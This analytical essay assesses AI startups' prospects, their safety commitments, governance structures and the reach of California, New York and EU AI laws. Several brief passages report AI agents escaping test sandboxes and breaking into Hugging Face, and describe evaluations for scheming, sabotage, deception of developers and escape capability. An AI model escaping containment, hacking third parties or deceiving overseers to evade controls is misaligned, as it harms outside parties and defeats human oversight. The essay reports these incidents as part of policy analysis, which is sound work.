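The test is stricter than it looks because Artificial Analysis lists the same model several times if it can run with different amounts of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 alone holds three of the top five places, so a startup could have the third-best model in the world and still fail. The test also suits AMI Labs badly, as FutureSearch concedes, because an index of mostly text-based tasks would barely reflect a breakthrough in world models.

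The median forecasts have moved considerably. In FutureSearch's November updates, *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* brings SSI's date forward to June 2030, and *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation* gives the same month for Thinking Machines. An earlier FutureSearch analysis had put SSI's median in early 2029. Reflection's date slipped to June 2034 after its first model disappointed.

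There are other reasons not to rely on any single date. FutureSearch sells forecasts, and a striking conclusion about famous founders helps advertise them. It gives Thinking Machines a 14 per cent chance of a top-ten model before 2028 on one page and 5 per cent on another. It also misdates Sutskever's interview with Patel to July 2026, eight months late, and so treats his softer view of early releases as recent. However, the ranges are wide enough to allow for most of these errors, and the broad ranking fits what each company has built and how much money it has raised.

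FutureSearch argues that backers of neolabs are betting against early superintelligence. It expects superhuman AI around 2031 and predicts that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious". This prediction fits its dates for Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs, but fits less well for SSI and Thinking Machines, whose latest medians come slightly before 2031.

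An investor might also expect superintelligence soon and accept long odds, as AMI Labs' backers may be doing. FutureSearch itself gives SSI a 10 per cent chance of reaching the frontier by November 2027. If reaching the frontier made SSI worth $400 billion, and failing made it worthless, someone who bought shares at its last reported valuation of $32 billion would need only an 8 per cent chance of success to break even. If success made SSI worth only $100 billion, the investor would need a 32 per cent chance, and FutureSearch gives SSI only about a one in ten chance of a reported valuation above $100 billion by the end of 2027. So the gamble makes sense only for someone who expects a very large payoff, but it doesn't require believing that AI progress will stall.

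### 0.29 gigawatts against ten

A data centre's power use gives a rough idea of how many chips it can run. FutureSearch expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and writes that OpenAI's Stargate programme is heading towards ten. Ten gigawatts would be about 34 times SSI's expected power. Even at the top of the forecast range, 1.09 gigawatts, SSI would have about a ninth as much power as OpenAI.

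Sutskever would reply that OpenAI needs most of its chips for customers. Suppose OpenAI keeps a quarter of them, or 2.5 gigawatts, for research. If it divides these equally among ten projects, each gets 0.25 gigawatts, slightly less than SSI has in total. So his argument about discovery holds even if OpenAI has 34 times SSI's capacity. But once one of the ten projects works, OpenAI can give it all 2.5 gigawatts, while SSI is already using everything it has. SSI's method would have to be nearly nine times as efficient to make up the difference. OpenAI may not have all ten gigawatts by the end of 2028, but if it has only half, SSI's method would still need to be more than four times as efficient.

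Money limits how far the startups can close this gap. FutureSearch estimates that the one gigawatt of computing Thinking Machines plans would cost about $50 billion. At that price, SSI's 0.29 gigawatts would cost $14.5 billion, more than FutureSearch expects the company to have raised by then. Renting spreads the cost but makes a startup dependent on the data centre's owner. Reflection pays about $150 million a month for chips at a data centre owned by SpaceX, which also owns xAI, one of the companies Reflection is trying to beat. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. The $4.6 billion Reflection has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent if it spent the money on nothing else.

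### Inkling and Beam against the leaders

Two neolabs have released large models that outsiders can test. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index now weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis keeps making the index harder, so each score in the table below is comparable only with the one beside it.

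| Model | When | Score | Comparison at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 41 | Frontier roughly 20 points higher |
| Beam 1.0 (Reflection) | October 2026 | 30 | 54 for fifth place |
| Beam 1.0 on the new version of the index | November 2026 | 18 | 46 to 47 for the best open-weights model |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November 2026 | 31 | 55 for tenth place |

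Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, was a respectable first attempt. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) put it three points ahead of the best previous open model from an American company. Inkling also used about 25,000 tokens per task, compared with 37,000 or more for three leading Chinese open models. But it ranks 41st of 42 on the Vals Index, another set of tests. The company described Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available", as Willison records, and offers it as a base that customers can adapt.

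Inkling uses 41 billion of its parameters for each token it processes, yet FutureSearch notes that it scored no better than a smaller model from the same family that uses 12 billion. This makes it less certain that the company will reach the frontier with its gigawatt of new chips, which are due to start arriving in early 2027.

Beam has a similar aim. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters that Reflection trained to finish tasks in fewer tokens, which makes each task cheaper. By the companies' own figures, Beam trails the best Chinese models at operating a computer through typed commands. The new version of the index lowered Beam's score from 30 to 18, though the model hadn't changed. But Beam is now 28 or 29 points behind the best open model, and FutureSearch gives Reflection a 5 per cent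 chance of having the best open model before 2028.

These are the companies' first large models. Reflection, whose main computing supply came online only in June, is already training a larger successor. But money and chips don't guarantee success. Meta has far more of both than any neolab, yet it had no model in the index's top ten in November.

The scores are also of little use for judging companies with unusual designs. The system that Sutskever compares to a 15-year-old might do badly on a test of what it already knows. The index measures how well a startup builds the same kind of model as the leaders, which is mostly what Thinking Machines and Reflection are trying to do.

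### Losing people to richer companies

A startup that depends on a few researchers can lose them in a week. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI, along with Sam Schoenholz, a founding team member. Lilian Weng followed them to OpenAI in July. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relays a report that she would work on recursive self-improvement there. Four of Thinking Machines' six original co-founders have now left.

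Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons. Established companies can pay millions in cash, or in shares that researchers can soon sell, while startups mostly offer shares that may never be worth anything. Established companies also have more chips, and products that people use. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures from Thinking Machines were mostly about money, and speculated that OpenAI saw a chance to damage the startup's fundraising. Talks about a $50 billion valuation collapsed after the January departures, according to a press report that FutureSearch cites.

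Researchers move in both directions between the startups and the established labs. Reflection grew from about 60 people to 230 in less than a year, and FutureSearch expects it to have 14 senior recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by August 2027, compared with three at SSI. Secrecy is easier with a very small team, and each researcher gets more computing power, but each departure does more damage.

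Three earlier startups lost their leaders to larger companies. Inflection AI had raised about $1.5 billion, more than Ineffable or AMI Labs has raised so far. In March 2024 it announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan and most of its staff. Adept had raised more than $400 million to build agents that operate software. That June, Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and several of his colleagues. In August, Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found Character.AI. Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, went on to help lead Google's work on its Gemini models.

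The three buyers hired the people they wanted and licensed the technology instead of acquiring the startups, which carried on without their leaders. Inflection's case is the most discouraging for neolabs, because Inflection had money, chips and a model near the frontier, and its founders still preferred to work at Microsoft.

Reflection AI could be the next startup absorbed by a larger company. In October, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia was in early talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it (*Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it*, 2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* that Nvidia could avoid a lengthy review by hiring Reflection's staff and taking its technology. By late November neither company had announced a deal.

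### Influence without catching up

A startup can affect the risk from AI without having a leading model. If it publishes a better way to train models, the companies with the most chips gain the most. A method that doubled what each chip could do would be equivalent to giving SSI another 0.29 gigawatts at the end of 2028, and OpenAI up to another ten. Reflection has published the recipes it used to train Beam after pretraining, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). The leaders probably learn little from these, because their models are much better than Beam. They could learn a great deal from a new kind of learner built by SSI or Ineffable, or from a better way to control such a learner. In the second case, the leaders' size would help safety.

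Selling the company, or losing its researchers to a leading lab, can have the same effect without the publicity. The buyer gets the method, the people who understand it and perhaps years of unpublished results, and outsiders can't examine the method or the results. A startup with a good idea and too few chips is an obvious acquisition target, as Meta's 2025 offer for SSI suggests.

Stronger open models already existed when Inkling and Beam appeared, but a model with a low overall score can still be strong in one area. Inkling came second to last on the Vals Index but 29th of 110 on MedScribe, one of Vals' medical benchmarks. A mediocre model could also be unusually good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers. In November, Reflection gave only approved commercial partners access to Laser, its tool that tests computer systems by attacking them autonomously.

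## Whether founding promises about safety last

Several of these startups have promised to be careful with what they build. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made similar promises in their early years, and their records show what happened when those promises became hard to keep.

### OpenAI's charter and its fifth of computing

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, while it was still a nonprofit. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

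OpenAI is not known to have ever acted on its promise to stop competing and help a rival that shares its values and is close to building AGI. It can easily find reasons not to, because it judges for itself which rivals qualify and can always claim to be ahead of them. The promise became harder to keep in 2019, when OpenAI created a profit-making arm, explaining that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. Since then, helping a rival would have meant telling investors that the company they had funded would stop competing.

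In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Because the pledge was based only on computing already secured, its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI's computing tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 2 per cent of the total two years later.

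OpenAI seems not to have delivered even that. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing several unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and said it was integrating the work into the rest of its research. That can be sensible, but OpenAI could still have published how much computing the work received, and it is not known to have done so.

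OpenAI has kept some less demanding promises. It publishes a safety framework, lets outsiders test its models before release and reports regularly on misuse it has stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment. But since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax some safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

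### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger safety commitment than OpenAI. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR proposed in 2023 that developers publish policies on dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The policy committed the company to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its safety measures weren't ready for the next level of capability.

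The policy's first serious test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons. It released the model with the stricter security and filters that the policy required in that case. Anthropic kept its promise, although about a week earlier it had narrowed the security standard to exclude some attacks by its own staff.

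Anthropic has also kept a promise that cost it money. It lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance and allow unrestricted use of its models. The Future of Life Institute records this, although its reviewers also criticise Anthropic's remaining military work.

In February 2026, when that dispute came to a head, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, and to publish regular risk reports. It has published these reports, and METR has publicly criticised one, so outsiders can now check more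 of the company's reasoning than they could in 2023.

Kaplan's argument is serious, because in the racing models a careful leader that stops can hand victory to a careless rival. But this was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise was meant for the situation the company was in by 2026, when it was at the frontier and had much more to lose. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do, and if every company will stop only when the others stop, none is obliged to stop first.

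On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The statement's organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so they are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do. The statement is better evidence that Anthropic has lost trust than that it has become more dangerous than its rivals. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first of nine companies in July, with a C+, though ranking first does not mean that it is safe.

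Twelve days later, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also said it would not make new frontier models generally available until it had better filters against misuse. Anthropic therefore paused, somewhat to its own disadvantage, even though it had dropped its duty to do so. But Amodei chose the length and conditions of the pause and can change both. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

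### xAI's late framework

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most founders have. In May 2024, his company xAI and 15 others promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft on time and said it would revise it within three months, but missed that deadline. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then the top model on the Intelligence Index, without a report on its safety tests. xAI published the final framework and the report in late August.

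xAI was trying to catch up with three larger labs in two years, and it is not known to have explained the delay. Musk has answered complaints about the lack of a safety department by saying that safety is everyone's job. The company now says in xAI's *Trust & Safety* that it is hiring safety researchers and publishes a detailed model card for each frontier model. One of these, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), covers biological and other weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

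xAI did eventually publish what it promised in Seoul, but the document does little to bind the company. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, who gave xAI an F overall, found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, no published tests of whether xAI's models could do AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The three companies dropped the promises that would have made them fall behind their rivals. Those that lasted were mostly promises to test and to publish, which took staff time. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon is a partial exception, since the company lost revenue but could continue training models. Three companies are a small sample, and all of them reached the frontier, where competition is strongest. A startup further back has less of a lead to protect, but it may face more pressure from investors because it runs out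 of money sooner.

### Who can sue, and who can remove whom

A founder who expects such pressure can try to write the promise into the company's legal form. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, as are Anthropic and OpenAI's main company. In Delaware, where most large American startups register, the directors of such a corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

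The legal duty to weigh other interests alongside profit protects directors who want to be careful. If investors sue because the company delayed a profitable release, the directors can answer that the law required them to consider those interests. But the duty does very little to make other directors careful. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. At the $40 billion valuation that Thinking Machines has discussed, 2 per cent would be $800 million. Users, researchers and people whom a model might harm can't bring such a case. Courts also accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made, and launching a model before a competitor does would usually meet that standard.

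A Delaware public benefit corporation must report on its public benefit to shareholders every two years, but it doesn't have to report to the public. Shareholders with a majority of the voting shares can also remove the status. xAI started as a benefit corporation, a similar form in Nevada, but had given up that status by May 2024, according to CNBC, and hardly anyone noticed for more than a year.

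Some founders instead keep voting control through shares with extra votes, which let them elect and dismiss directors even after selling most of the company. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines outweighed those of all the other directors combined. A founder with that much power can refuse a takeover or ignore investors who want an early release, but nobody inside the company can hold the founder to a promise. Shareholders can sue a controlling founder for enriching himself at their expense, but not for changing his mind about risk. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, one of the four companies that weakened their pledges to pause. At a startup like SSI, whose founder has already softened his original plan, voting control protects the founder's decisions even if he abandons his earlier promises.

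A nonprofit parent can dismiss the people who run the company because it appoints the company's directors. It has no shareholders, so its own directors are accountable mainly for pursuing its mission, which state attorneys general can enforce in court. OpenAI's board used this power to remove Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff. A startup that depends on 50 irreplaceable researchers could lose them all even more easily.

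When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model, and the company's directors must not consider shareholders' profits when making decisions about safety. These terms are stronger than any the startups are known to have accepted, because a public official can enforce them. Their main weakness was that nearly all the same people sat on both boards at the time, so the nonprofit's directors would mostly be overruling their own decisions at the company.

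At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares elects a majority of the board. In theory, the trust could replace directors who abandoned the company's purpose. It didn't stop Anthropic from dropping the promise to pause, perhaps because the trust's members agreed with the change. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent.

### What the startups have put in writing

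In the table below, "none found" means there was no sign of such a measure by early December 2026. A company may have measures it keeps private.

| Company | Safety framework | Named safety staff | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside evaluation | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Outline; fuller version promised | Has a safety team; no names found | Yes, with conclusions but no scores | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI, Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation, by press accounts |
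| Reflection AI | Yes, by its own account | Hiring; no names found | Technical report on Beam, by its own account | Andon Labs | None found |
| Ineffable Intelligence | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| AMI Labs | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Recursive Superintelligence | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
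| Flapping Airplanes | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Discovery Loop | None found | None found | None found | None found | Public benefit corporation |

Thinking Machines Lab has published the most about its safety testing. Before releasing Inkling in July, it tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether the model could put that knowledge to use. It also gave early access to four organisations: Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Because the company named the testers and what each tested for, others can ask them questions, which most promises about safety don't allow.

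The numbers are less complete. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling scored 78 per cent on a test of whether models resist disguised requests for dangerous help, compared with 96 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 36 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Inkling did better than Fable on harmless requests that look dangerous, scoring 96 per cent against 55. But the model card gives no scores for dangerous abilities, only conclusions, such as that Inkling is "materially below frontier capabilities" in the skills it would need to escape control. Readers can't see how far below, so they can't tell whether Inkling's successor is likely to reach that level.

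Thinking Machines Lab proposes to release stronger models in stages. A few defenders would get access first, then the public through a service that the company monitors, and then the company would publish the weights. It admits that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step or what should stop it, and has promised a fuller framework with "stop conditions". There was no sign of that framework when the company released Inkling 2 Small in November, and until those conditions are defined, it is hard for the company to break its promise to stop.

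Reflection AI appears to have kept its promise, made in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence*, to evaluate its models before release. In a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, the company says it has published an Open Safety Framework and a Beam Safety Technical Report. The person it hires will test models for help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, for manipulation and for loss of control, and will check that each model meets the company's risk thresholds before release. That suggests Reflection has thresholds, which would put it ahead of Thinking Machines. But these are duties for a future employee, so they show Reflection's intentions rather than its findings about Beam. The advertisement also mentions a partnership with Andon Labs, in which Beam runs a real business while the companies watch what it does.

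Reflection announced Beam on 5 October and published the weights 11 days later. According to Deutscher, it also released tools for measuring how customising the model changes its guardrails. A hospital that retrains Beam on its own records could use these tools to check whether it has accidentally weakened a safeguard, but they won't deter anyone who is trying to remove one.

Both companies have so far largely acted as they said they would, which counts in their favour, but neither has had to give up much to do so. Their models were well behind the frontier, so careful testing was unlikely to find anything that would force them to withhold a release. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept their promises at that stage.

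### Ratings that leave the startups out

None of the eight startups appears in the *AI Safety Index*. The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers, using evidence it had gathered by 3 June 2026, six weeks before Thinking Machines released Inkling. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

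Companies get little credit in these grades for merely publishing a framework. xAI received a D for its framework, and no company scored above D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. A startup that had published nothing would presumably fail, as DeepSeek and Mistral did.

The index also reflects the institute's views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. SSI could hardly endorse that statement, whatever precautions it took. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users choose their own safety controls. Mistral is partly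 right, since one indicator covers protecting safeguards against retraining, which nobody can reliably do once a model's weights are public. But an open model's developer can still publish its tests and say what result would stop a release. Thinking Machines has published its tests and promised to say what result would stop a release.

### Whether a lab without a product has anything to disclose

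Most of these companies have released nothing, which is the natural defence of all those empty cells. Outsiders can't test a model that doesn't exist, and rivals might learn from a report on an unfinished one how it works. This is a good defence for Flapping Airplanes and AMI Labs, since it would be odd to expect a long document on biological weapons from either.

This defence is weaker against dangers that arise before release. The OpenAI agent that escaped from its sandbox in September did so during testing. Thieves can steal weights that a company never meant to publish, and a system that does AI research can cause trouble even if it has no customers. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess such risks before its own staff use a model widely, and the same advice applies to Recursive and Discovery Loop, which use their research agents in-house. Recursive has also released a model,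 Flint, so the defence no longer fully applies to it.

A framework is also a promise about the future, so a company can write one before it has anything to test. Magic, one of the coding startups that the established labs later overtook, did this in July 2024 with its *AGI Readiness Policy*. In it, Magic named a public programming benchmark and promised to have a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place once its models scored above 50 per cent. The benchmark was a crude measure of danger, but anyone could check the score. Magic had no widely available product at the time, and it published the policy without revealing anything about its methods.

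SSI could likewise fill the gaps in its founding statement without revealing its research. It could also say who has the authority to stop a training run and how employees could report a concern. Laws may eventually require large developers to publish some of this, but no law prevents SSI from publishing it now. SSI has less excuse for its silence than the smaller startups do, because it has raised far more money and says its research is ready to scale.

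## Whether laws and agreements between companies reach the startups

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws require very little of a company that has raised billions of dollars but earns almost nothing and has released no model. The American laws place their main duties on companies with large revenues, and the European one applies mainly once a model is on the market. The leading labs have begun to propose slowing down together, but an agreement to do so would not bind a startup that didn't join.

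### California's two thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

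A frontier developer below the revenue line has only a few duties. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a short report giving details such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

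A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

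Investment doesn't count as revenue, so SSI, which has raised about $8 billion and sold nothing, could train a model far above the computing threshold without being required to have a safety framework. A takeover could immediately change whether a startup is covered, because the revenue of its affiliates counts too. An affiliate is any company that controls the startup or is under its control. If Nvidia bought Reflection AI, Nvidia's revenue would count. Nvidia's minority stakes in SSI and Thinking Machines presumably don't amount to control.

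Legislators chose this design deliberately. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also stated in the act that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need more legislation.

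California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the act's definitions, and the act tells it to make sure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A company with $8 billion is well resourced by ordinary standards, so the department has a good reason to recommend counting capital or spending on computing as well as revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats which companies to cover as an open question. It adds that California has yet to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement.

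### Incidents that nobody has to report

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If thieves stole SSI's most powerful model, SSI would have to report the theft only if somebody died or was hurt as a result. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

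An incident in July 2026 showed how much SB 53, California's first AI safety law, leaves out. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, but the state said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had once opposed the act but then asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing.

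The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, and there is no sign that legislators amended SB 53. They did pass AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised framework for auditing AI through independent verification organisations, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. A startup could have its precautions checked by such an auditor without publishing its research.

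The gap in reporting matters more at a secretive startup than at OpenAI. Hugging Face could itself have gone public about the break-in, but if a startup's research agent escaped its sandbox and damaged only the startup's own systems, nobody outside would find out unless an employee spoke up.

### Which side of the line Inkling falls on

A common rule gives a rough estimate of how much computing a model's training took:

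training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Thinking Machines' first model, Inkling, has 41 billion active parameters. The number of training tokens is unconfirmed, so its training compute can only be estimated as a range. If Inkling trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 did, its training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. With three times as many tokens, it would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵. Inkling would have needed roughly 400 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

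The rule leaves out some of the computing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from only some of them, and Thinking Machines may have used a lot of computing on this. Inkling also learned from data that other companies' models had produced, and SB 53 doesn't mention the computing used to make training data. But this extra computing would have to total at least eight times the estimate for the main training run to put Inkling over the threshold, which is unlikely. SB 53 therefore probably required nothing of Thinking Machines when it released Inkling, not even the short report, and the company published its tests voluntarily.

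A larger successor could easily cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 29,000 of them would reach the threshold in 100 days. FutureSearch expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts of power at the end of 2028. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, that would run enough H100s to reach it in two weeks.

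### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same two thresholds as SB 53 and largely the same duties, but it does not protect whistleblowers. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and large developers can face a penalty of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. Large private developers must also disclose everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of them. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model that SSI kept in California.

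The amendment made the act much weaker for startups. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original version defined large developers by their computing, while the amended one defines them by revenue. A startup that spends a billion dollars on chips and earns nothing could have qualified under the original definition but can't under the amended one.

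The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although open models are exempt from most of the documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack, even if the weights are open. Inkling could be above or below the EU threshold. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a company without revenue could be fined up to €15 million.

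These duties began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that became law in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), delayed other parts of the Act but not these duties (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act leaves an important gap for startups. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A recital confirms that the exemption includes research aimed at a future product. A company taking a straight shot at superintelligence, without releasing other products first, could therefore work for ten years and have no duties under the Act until the end.

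It is less clear whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model that a company puts to work on its own research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls the question open. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before their release. But if a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the Act treats the model as having been put on the market. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use, and an agent that does research needs tools and access to computers, so its model will nearly always be part of a larger system. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive of two arguments for covering such models.

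A recital also exempts purely internal processes if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Recursive Superintelligence would have trouble relying on that exemption, because its research system helped with nearly every part of Flint, a model it has released. But the Act covers a company's own use of a system only if that use takes place in the EU, which excludes work in London or California. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if a foreign lab shared the system's output with staff in the EU. AMI Labs has its headquarters in Paris, so it can't rely on being outside the EU.

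### Three kinds of startup

The table applies the laws to three kinds of startup with revenues under $500 million. "Above" and "below" refer to each law's computing threshold.

| Startup | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive lab with no product, such as SSI | Below: nothing. Above: report incidents, protect whistleblowers, don't mislead | Below: nothing. Above: report incidents and don't mislead, if the model has a link to New York | Nothing while the work remains research |
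| Lab that releases open weights, such as Thinking Machines | Below: nothing. Above: the same, plus a short report on release | Below: nothing. Above: the same, plus a short report on release | Below: copyright policy and summary of training data. Above: also documentation, safety tests, incident reports and security |
| Lab that runs self-improving systems internally, such as Recursive | As for the secretive lab; nothing if its agents use only other companies' models | As for the secretive lab | Disputed, and depends on use in the EU |

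The laws are weakest for the self-improving lab. SB 53 requires reports on the risks of internal use, but only from large developers. The computing threshold also applies to one model at a time, so it could miss dangerous discoveries that agents make through many small experiments. If a lab's agents ran 5,000 experiments, each training a small model with 10²² operations, the total would be 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but each model would use less than a thousandth of the threshold.

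### Whether Washington will override the states

These modest state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By early December, there was no sign that Congress had passed it or any other law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

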